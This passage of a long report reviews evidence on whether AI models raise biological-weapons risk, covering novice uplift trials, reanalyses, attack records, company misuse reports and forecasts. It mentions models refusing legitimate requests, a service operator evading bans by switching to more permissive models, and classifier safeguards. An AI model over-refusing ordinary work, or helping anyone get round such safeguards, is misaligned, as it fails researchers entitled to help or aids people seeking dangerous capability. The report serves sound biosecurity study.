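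SecureBio does not claim to have closed the gap, and Mueller and Donoughe made this open question a main focus of SecureBio's work for 2026. SecureBio argues for testing in the meantime because expert troubleshooting is useful for both good and harmful purposes, and companies should know whether a model can provide it before they release the model. In 2024, companies released models that could provide it, and nobody had measured this ability. SecureBio recommends that public models withhold expert guidance on the most dangerous methods and that legitimate researchers keep access.

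This argument requires only that companies be careful when they can no longer rule out danger, even if a high score does not prove it. Ho and Berg took a similar view of Anthropic's decision to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. They found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in acting anyway.

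## Trials with novices at the computer and at the laboratory bench

Two papers from February 2026 measured how much novices gain from working with a model, which a test of the model alone cannot show. In the first, which set tasks at a computer, novices with models did far better than novices who had only the internet. In the second, which set tasks at a laboratory bench, novices with models did no better on the main measure. Both teams used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain the different results.

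### A fourfold gain at the computer

Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran the computer study with SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) defines novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Of the 57 recruited, ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one long coding or design task, with or without models.

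The tasks came from eight benchmarks, including SecureBio's virology test and its private tests on molecular biology and pathogens. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with access to models could consult several and compare their answers.

The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those without, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy was about 5 percent without models and just over 17 percent with them, an increase of about three and a half times.

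Expert scores were available for four of the benchmarks, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On the virology test, novices with models averaged 27.7 percent, experts 22.2 percent, and novices with only the internet 5.1 percent. On the pathogen test, the same groups averaged 41.3, 31.0 and 10.4 percent. Experts scored higher than novices with models in molecular biology, by 32.5 percent to 25.3. The experts worked without models or colleagues and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time.

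The virology test was bound to produce a large gap, because SecureBio had kept only questions that laypeople failed to answer with web searches. The ratio between the two groups therefore depends partly on that selection.

Models did not help novices on one benchmark, a long design task in virology. Novices without models averaged 58 percent and those with them 53 percent, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main published paper on the subject, and they suspect that this meant participants mostly had to read the source rather than find it. If so, much of a model's benefit lies in finding and explaining the right source, and someone who already has it gains less. The result is less reliable because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

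The study has other weaknesses. Ten people answered nearly all the written questions, so one or two unusually good or careless participants could move the averages. They switched between conditions in a fixed pattern, not at random. Everyone knew whether they had a model, and those without one may have made less effort, especially since most of those answering written questions were hourly staff who got no bonus for correct answers. Some participants had experience testing language models, which most novices lack. A few participants found questions from two of the public benchmarks online. Still, even the bottom of the confidence interval is a large effect, and these flaws would have to be severe to remove it.

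The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 percent, almost twice the score of novices who had models to help them. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The study therefore partly measured whether people would submit a good answer when a model gave them one.

Zhang and colleagues found no sign of difficulty with safeguards for 89.6 percent of participants using models, and they concluded that refusals hardly hinder misuse. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because many of the questions concern standard laboratory methods, which a model should be willing to discuss, and only 11 percent of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released with its stronger biological protections.

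Scale AI summed up the study by saying that years of biological training "can, in some cases, be approximated in hours". That is a fair description of the results on written tests, but Zhang and colleagues called the effect on physical laboratory work an urgent open question.

### Eight weeks at the bench

Most earlier trials of hands-on work were very small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a test protein, some with a reasoning model and some with only the internet. With ten participants, only a very large effect could have been distinguished from chance.

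Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial fifteen times as large in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological subject, so they were not representative of the public.

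The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Three core tasks represented stages of making a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two tasks were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous.

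Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions and no teacher. They had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, so refusals were less likely to limit participants than in RAND's planning trial. The group without AI could use search engines, videos and forums, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

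The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 did, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for single tasks.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
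| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The p-value for the main measure was 0.759. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, in which only a difference in favour of the models counts as evidence.

Growing cells was the one task with a clear sign of uplift. Success rates were 69 percent with models and 55 percent without, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80 and 62.5 percent (p = 0.025). People with models also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. However, the researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125. Excluding dropouts can also bias a randomized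 comparison, although the groups lost similar numbers, 13 and 12.

More than half of the beginners in the internet group learned to keep human cells alive from websites and videos, although researchers usually learn this from a mentor. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this challenges the idea that tacit knowledge makes the task hard. It suggests that part of the supposed barrier was already weak before chatbots.

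### Small gains along the way

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42. The 95 percent credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95 percent chance that the true factor lies in that range if the assumptions behind the calculation hold. Under the same assumptions, there is an 85.5 percent chance that the AI models helped at all. They probably helped a little and are unlikely to have tripled anyone's chances of success. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, which they had registered in advance.

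Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At every step except the last step of cloning, more people completed it with models than without. These results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four. A few extra people getting started can therefore raise the figures for a whole task. An analysis that allowed for the order of the steps still put the chance that models helped people get further at 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task. That is fairly good evidence that models helped people begin unfamiliar work and get some way into it.

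Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without models became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least, so lack of use alone probably doesn't explain the small effect. But 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph is often the easiest way to describe a failed experiment.

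### A harder course than anyone expected

The trial had low statistical power. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks, which would have given them a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference with 75 people in each group. But the success rate they saw was 6.6 percent. At that rate, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17 percent.

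The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one. Active Site admits in its summary that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

Almost all of the error in the team's forecasts came from two tasks, cloning and virus production. Based on pilot simulations, the team expected 53 percent of the internet group to succeed at growing cells, and 55 percent did. It expected 58.5 percent to succeed at cloning and 42 percent at virus production, but only 18 percent and 12 percent did. The virus production result was this low even though the team had relaxed the standard for success, because it had given participants too little material to meet the original one. It made this change before learning which group anyone was in, so it could not have favoured either group.

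Outsiders were also too optimistic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey of 77 people that Parry, Williams and colleagues ran for the Forecasting Research Institute before the results came out. Those surveyed included superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Group | Forecast, internet only | Forecast, with models |
|---|---|---|
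| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, though they expected a smaller relative gain from the models than the superforecasters did. Their main mistake was underestimating how hard beginners would find the work. The ranking of the groups is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists.

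Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Such a small change makes sense if the forecasters saw the trial as evidence about one obstacle among many. If a later trial found success rates of 25 percent with models and 5 percent without, their median estimate would rise to 0.7 percent.

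The trial also left out much of what would make a real attempt difficult. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But participants had only 156 hours and could not study at home, while a determined person might spend a year. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

### Who paid and who advised

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. The Forum's members include the companies whose models were tested. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. But the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board, which advised on the design, assessed whether publishing the results would be dangerous, and authorised publication.

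The trial was not independent of SecureBio or RAND either, since staff from both helped design and run it, as did staff from six AI companies. SecureBio's Jasper Götting, an author of the Scale AI study, was also on the three-person committee that decided which participants had attended enough sessions to be included in the secondary analysis. The committee did not know which participants had used models.

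These ties could create opposite biases, since an AI company might welcome a finding of no uplift and a biosecurity group might find the opposite more useful. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, published their code and kept the assessors from knowing what each participant had used, which would have made it hard to bias the result. Most of the planning trials had weaker safeguards.

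### Wrong choices before the hands-on work

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND published a closer analysis of the cloning task. Participants first had to decide which pieces of DNA to combine and by what method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had recorded correct requests from 56 of the 60 people in the model group who asked for materials. Only 12 people went on to succeed, so the hands-on work seemed to be the main obstacle.

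Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 participants had asked for several pieces, including the right ones, but had then used the wrong ones. The team therefore checked the participants' notebooks to see what each had used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the cloning task, model group | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
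| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people started the hands-on work with a choice that could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. From the chat logs, Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the models often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models frequently produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Wrong advice therefore explains part of the null result, and lack of manual skill explains less of it than the original figures implied.

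The 41 percent is probably higher than the others would have achieved had they chosen correctly, because people who did so may also have been more careful or more able at the bench. The internet group faced the same choice without a model and did about as well at cloning overall. The models failed to remove a difficulty that everyone had, even though software should have been most useful in this part of the task.

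Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, roughly 25 of the 77 would have completed the cloning task. That would be about 32 percent instead of 16, well above the internet group's 18 percent.

The effect on the main measure would be smaller. Only 14 people with models produced the harmless virus, so even with perfect cloning, at most 14 of the 77 (18 percent) could have completed all three core tasks. The limit would be higher if people had used the time they saved on cloning to practise virus production, or if newer models also gave better help with that. The reanalysis is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it does not show how much, because it corrected a model's answer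 without observing a novice use it.

SecureBio and RAND are both Open Philanthropy-funded groups, and SecureBio also had a more specific interest in the outcome because it licenses written tests to AI companies. A trial in which high-scoring models barely helped anyone makes those tests look less useful as warnings, though they regain some importance if the models failed because of errors that newer ones avoid.

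SecureBio's staff had also taken a position nine days earlier, when Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists risk relying too much on people's inexperience. Mak co-wrote both pieces. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and the original team's remarks about faulty advice support them. The forecast about newer models depends more on the re-analysts' judgement, and a test by researchers with no stake in the written benchmarks would be stronger evidence.

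### Why the two results can both be right

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57, in two separate groups | 153, assigned at random |
| Work | Written questions, coding and design | Practical laboratory tasks |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on a task | 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Measure | Accuracy of answers | Completion of three core tasks |
| Without models | About 5% | 6.6% |
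| With models | Just over 17% | 5.2% |
| Estimated effect | Odds 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) | Success 0.79 times as high (0.24 to 2.62); later pooled estimate 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The gap between the two results looks wider than it is because the computer study's 4.16 is a ratio of odds, while the 1.42 from Hong and colleagues is a ratio of success rates. As a ratio of success rates, the computer study's result is about 3.5. That is still above the top of Hong and colleagues' interval, so a real difference remains.

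The difference between the computer and bench results comes mostly from how much the novice has to do. In a written test, the model can produce the whole answer and the novice only has to submit it, whereas at the bench the novice has to carry out every instruction, notice when something goes wrong and try again. Videos are also a much better alternative to a chatbot for learning to handle cells than for answering a question that SecureBio has made hard to search for.

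A laboratory project also requires many steps to succeed in sequence. Suppose a novice has a 50 percent chance of completing each of three independent tasks. The chance of completing all three is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. If a model raises the chance for one task to 70 percent and leaves the others unchanged, the overall chance rises only to 17.5 percent. A trial of 153 people could easily fail to detect that increase, although the gain would look large in a test of the one task alone.

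The novices at the bench also had to work out what to ask. In written tests, specialists have already picked out the relevant facts and written precise questions. Hong and colleagues suggest that a beginner may not know what to ask, or recognise a bad answer. Novices in the computer study also trusted wrong answers. When those with models said they were 100 percent confident, they scored only about 45 percent on average. Mistakes matter more in a laboratory than in a written test, because a wrong answer can delay the work by a week.

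Recent benchmarks suggest that even the newest models also struggle when nobody has framed the question for them. In *LabBench* (not the older LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to decide on the next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the marking criteria. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to a one-sentence hint showed that they had the knowledge to do so. The benchmark has only 20 tasks, and its markers treat the experiment the laboratory actually ran as the right answer, which it may not always have been.

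OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduced 100 routine tasks based on raw data. It argued that benchmarks built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory evidence. A novice's photograph of a failed experiment is evidence of this ambiguous kind.

### Newer models and later trials

Laboratory trials lag far behind the models. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, noted that companies released four new leading models while the trial was running. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the models participants used at the start were at least eight months old. Models have since improved a good deal on SecureBio's virology test, and the trial did not measure how much the newer ones can help a novice.

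Active Site has since planned a new study of novices in 2026. MATS's *Active Site*, a page written to recruit research fellows, says the dataset will include chat logs, weekly notebook entries, surveys and results for each task, but it reports no findings. The fellows could combine the data with earlier studies to estimate how the same people might have done with a different model. They could also build a simulated laboratory for testing new models quickly, and check its predictions against physical experiments.

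The median forecast collected by Parry and colleagues was that 7 percent of people with models would complete the core tasks if the 2025 trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. These forecasts predate the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis, which might have raised them. The forecasters had also just been surprised by how badly novices did, and may have overcorrected.

AI's abilities in biology may improve suddenly. In September 2026, Semafor reported that an AI safety expert had warned the Financial Times of a "'Mythos' moment" for biology, a reference to the Anthropic model that can find vulnerabilities in most software. If AI made a similar jump in biology, trials run every few years might not detect it until long after companies had released the model.

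Righetti proposed running large trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores still mean what people take them to mean. The first trial cost $1.9 million, compared with his estimates of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and $0.4 million for the virology test. Most of that cost is fixed, so adding another model is relatively cheap. He considered staff scarcer than money, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year. He also thought trials might underestimate what people could do outside them, because participants need time to learn to use a model well and other developers may take months to build useful tools around it.

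His schedule depends on being able to reverse a decision. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than the company thought, the company can tighten the safeguards if the model runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Trials with novices are also relevant mainly to the lower thresholds in companies' frameworks. Righetti expects it to be much harder to study whether models help expert teams develop new weapons. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before, and the research could be dangerous.

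## Recorded attacks, observed misuse and expert forecasts

Trials measure what people can do with a model when researchers ask them to try, but they do not show how often anyone would try for real. The available evidence on that comes from past attacks, AI companies' observations of their users, and forecasts.

### Attacks on record

Biological terrorism has been very rare. In the report on RAND's planning trial, Mouton and colleagues counted 36 biological attacks among the 209,706 attacks recorded over fifty years in the Global Terrorism Database, a public list of attacks by people and groups outside government. The biological attacks killed about nine people in all, an average of 0.25 each, with a median of zero. The report misprints their share of all attacks as 0.0001 percent, but its own figures give about 0.017 percent, or one attack in roughly 5,800, which is about 170 times higher.

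The count alone does not show why there were so few attacks. Mouton and colleagues point to the difficulty of carrying one out with limited means while avoiding the police. If they are right, a model that makes the work easier could lead to more attacks. But terrorists may prefer guns and bombs because they are cheaper and more reliable, in which case a better model would change little.

The best-known attempt suggests that difficulty matters. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had thousands of followers, plenty of money and members with scientific training. It tried several times in the early 1990s to attack people with biological agents, but these attacks caused no known deaths. Mouton and colleagues attribute the failures to a poor understanding of the bacterium involved. The cult also had trouble producing effective material and spreading it, and could not ask outside specialists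 what it was doing wrong because it worked in secret. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people by releasing a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway.

Both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge can cite this case. Money and degrees did not make up for the cult's lack of experience, which supports the view that practical skill is the main barrier. But a good adviser might have caught some of the cult's mistakes, and leading models now outscore virologists on questions about failed experiments. A model would have been less help with building equipment or keeping the work hidden. The cult also used a chemical weapon. A group set on killing people may turn to whatever works, so an obstacle in biology can divert an attack without preventing it.

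### Why a low base rate settles little

No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. That is reassuring, but fifty years is a short time in which to look for a rare event. If the chance had been 1 percent every year, the probability of seeing no such attack in fifty years would still have been

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61, or 61 percent.

Such a long quiet period would have a probability below 5 percent only if the annual chance were about 6 percent or higher. The historical record is therefore good evidence against a very high risk, but it barely helps distinguish an annual chance of one in a hundred from one in a thousand.

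The average death toll is even less informative, because a single attack with a contagious disease could outweigh all the others combined. An attack that killed a million people would raise the average for biological attacks from 0.25 deaths to about 27,000.

The record suggests that biological attacks were not already easy. Terrorists carried out fewer than one a year, and most of those attacks killed nobody. If there had been an easy method, more terrorists would probably have used it. But the record comes from decades before capable chatbots existed. If AI greatly increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, the old rate no longer applies.

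### Five research projects that used Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic published what it believed was the first evidence from any company that people might be using its products to develop biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five such cases from the previous eight months, alongside many more cases of hacking, surveillance and propaganda.

| Subject of the research | Reason for concern | What Claude did |
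|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Plans to make it spread better and evade immunity, at a military institute | Filters blocked a grant application; Claude later helped to edit research papers |
| Bird flu | Plans to study how the virus adapts to mammals | Weeks of help with planning and data analysis |
| Viruses related to smallpox | Work on how they evade the immune system | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
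| Animal venoms | Could lead to painkillers or to paralysing agents | Helped to build a catalogue and a design system |
| Toxins and a viral protein | A state research programme; vague descriptions in progress reports | Helped with computer-based redesign and with the reports |

All five cases involved working scientists who used Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and said it was not accusing them of intending harm. It called the cases evidence of dual-use research (work that could serve medicine or weapons) by people linked to states it is concerned about, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

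Anthropic's claims about uplift were modest too. It judged that the bird flu researcher had received mainly clerical help, because its filters had confined the work to its weakest models. Claude Opus 5 contributed more to the grant application on viruses related to smallpox, supplying the central hypothesis and the experimental design. But the applicant apparently had access to a high-security laboratory, and even a good application leaves most of the work of an experiment to be done.

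Unlike the novice in the companies' lower thresholds, these people had training, colleagues and, in some cases, probably the viruses themselves. That makes their cases more relevant to the higher thresholds.

The bans were only partly effective. The operator of a service that had given dozens of life scientists access to Claude was back within days. The operator also began using more permissive models from other companies for requests that Claude would refuse, which illustrates the problem of marginal risk.

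Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such work is. It also ran a broader search, covering 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### How outsiders read the cases

Several readers were more certain than Anthropic that the cases involved weapons development. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official now at the Council on Strategic Risks, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic had not said that anyone was developing weapons, and its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company did not know whether the research on the mosquito-borne virus was meant for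 that purpose.

Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought the report was real-world evidence for the fear that bad actors were covertly using AI to build pathogens. She and Weber reviewed it before publication. Weber, whose organisation has received Open Philanthropy money, concluded, as Anthropic did, that only trusted researchers should have access to models this capable in biology.

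The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina was more sceptical about AI's effect. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), she wrote that in these cases AI sped up access to knowledge, but the physical work remained. She too presented the cases as attempts to do harm, and described the venom project as an effort to make toxins more dangerous. Anthropic, however, had written that the project's stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines. It banned the venom researcher and the one working on toxins for evading its regional restrictions, not for biological misuse.

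The report's timing and recommendations are also reasons for some caution. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety two days before the report came out, according to the American radio station WDBO. The report recommends checking users' identities and keeping records of their conversations, which suits a company that already restricts access. The cases may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot check them without the conversations.

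### Requests to ChatGPT

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had found hundreds of people asking ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, beginning in the summer of 2025. Pearl (2026) summarised the findings in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. OpenAI said most of the questions were about poisons. Specialists who later read the exchanges judged some of the answers accurate enough to be deadly, and some were simple enough for a high school student to follow. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. The company says it notifies them when it finds a credible threat.

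The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI lowered its internal risk rating for GPT-5 that autumn, although employees were still finding problematic answers. Executives had reportedly warned staff against refusing too often, because they did not want to block health researchers.

These users are closer to the amateurs described in the lower thresholds. But ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so a few hundred is around one in a million, and asking a question takes far less commitment than acting on the answer. Some were probably curious or testing the model. Pearl thought reliable books were probably more dangerous than chatbots for now. He cited a New York Times report that members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram had asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for an attack, which they could also have learned from a decent manual.

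OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and gave repression, scams, cyberattacks and covert influence campaigns as examples. It thought these users were working faster with AI but not gaining new offensive abilities. That judgement does not carry over to biology, where the worry is about people who do not already have a method for AI to speed up.

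### What company logs can and cannot show

Logs are good evidence of interest because they show what people asked, whether the model answered, how long people persisted and whether they came back after a ban. The scientists who went to such trouble to get access to Claude evidently found it useful.

Logs are much weaker evidence of intent. The same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon, and a careful weapons developer would describe it as vaccine research. Users themselves may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic science or defence.

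Attackers are harder to identify because they are rare. Suppose that ten out of a million people who ask a chatbot about biology are planning an attack. A filter that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, would flag about 1,009 people, fewer than 1 percent of whom would be planning an attack. To tell the attackers from the others, a company would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as who the person works for.

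Uplift is even harder to judge from logs, because they have no comparison group. A company can see that Claude wrote a grant application in an hour, but not how long the scientist would have taken alone or how good the result would have been. Specialists can confirm that an answer is correct without knowing whether the user could have found it elsewhere or ever used it. Even the user may misjudge how much the model helped, as did the team in RAND's trial that praised its chatbot but came last.

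A lack of alarming logs would not prove much either. Companies mostly investigate what their filters flag, they agree not to store some customers' conversations, and they have no logs from people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Forecasters can combine all this evidence into a single estimate of risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

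The participants then revised their estimates for 13 hypothetical advances in AI and for several safeguards. The table gives the specialists' median answers and the average time between epidemics that each would imply if the risk stayed constant.

| Assumption | Chance in one year | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 330 years |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on SecureBio's virology test | 1.5% | 67 years |
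| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% | 250 years |

The specialists therefore expected the annual risk to rise fivefold, or by 1.2 percentage points, if AI passed SecureBio's test. Since the forecast was for an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, that increase amounts to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

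The specialists estimated that three safeguards together would remove nearly 90 percent of the added risk: keeping the leading models' weights private, making it harder to trick models into giving dangerous answers, and requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen customers and orders. Developers have since released the weights of capable models, including Kimi K3 and Beam, so the estimate better describes what a full set of safeguards might achieve than what companies have achieved.

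The study was not independent of the groups that warned about the risk. Its authors include Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, Emily Soice, who led the MIT classroom exercise, and Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial. Many participants came from biosecurity think tanks or had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, where people who consider the danger serious are probably overrepresented. The institute's account of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, names no funder, though Open Philanthropy has made grants to the institute for its wider forecasting work.

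### How far to trust the forecasts

Nobody can check these numbers in a reasonable time. A 2028 without such an epidemic would be almost equally consistent with 0.3 percent and 1.5 percent. The chance of fifty years without one is 86 percent at the lower rate and 47 percent at the higher, so even that would favour the lower estimate by less than two to one. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve quickly and often, and it is uncertain how well their skill transfers to events this rare.

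Most participants in the study expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. Working with SecureBio, the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

It is unclear whether the specialists' estimate should have risen to 1.5 percent, as this implies if taken literally. Someone who expects a model to pass the test in the 2030s may imagine a system that is also far more capable in every other way. When a model passed years early without those abilities, the result was probably less alarming than the question had made it sound. The later forecasts collected for the Active Site trial fit this explanation, because they started from a median of only 0.3 percent for a similar disaster. The two groups and questions were not identical, so the comparison is only suggestive.

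Parry and colleagues also found that estimates moved closer together after people saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. People may have converged because they had better information, but they may also have adjusted towards the group, so their agreement does not show that they are right.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Bridget Williams reports that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament generally gave lower chances of biological catastrophe than specialists did, except for catastrophe from natural disease, on which the two groups nearly agreed. Specialists know more about biology, but people also tend to choose a field because they think the problem it addresses is serious.

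Opinion surveys provide even less information about the size of the risk. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology in which 70 percent of more than 100 national security experts said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. An expert could agree with that whether they expected the risk to rise from 0.3 percent to 0.4 percent or to 10 percent.

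A more transparent method is to estimate each step separately. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts model test results into risk estimates, using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and helps them plan an attack. Readers who disagree with an assumption can replace it and see how the total changes. The weakest input is still the number of capable people who would want to cause an epidemic, because there have been few attacks and logs are poor evidence of intent.

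## Whether the evidence justified the priority over other risks

By spring 2025, nobody had published a large laboratory trial of novices using AI models, and the planning trials had produced conflicting results. Anthropic and OpenAI still strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse that year, though neither claimed to have shown that its model was dangerous. Whether they were right to act depends on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do, and on whether they would have accepted equally uncertain evidence about other risks.

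### Two decisions made under doubt

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the protections of ASL-3, its third safety level. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and had adopted it as a precaution. When Anthropic announced the decision, it explained that its policy required the stronger protections if a model had reached the threshold, or if staff had not yet established that it was far enough below.

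Anthropic had some evidence for its decision. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on several weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. In Anthropic's small planning trial, people who used Opus 4 scored far higher than the control group. But the decision did not depend entirely on these results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to protect its next top model whether or not tests showed a need, so that it could practise using the safeguards before it had to rely on them. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 kept the older protections because its results did not come near the threshold.

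The new safeguards used classifiers, AI models that check requests and answers as they pass, to block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons, so biology took priority even within CBRN. Anthropic had consulted specialists from SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and elsewhere, and concluded that most of the danger lay in help with long, difficult projects over many exchanges, so it did not try to block every isolated fact. It expected the safeguards to need a moderate amount of extra computing and said it might remove them if Opus 4 did not need them.

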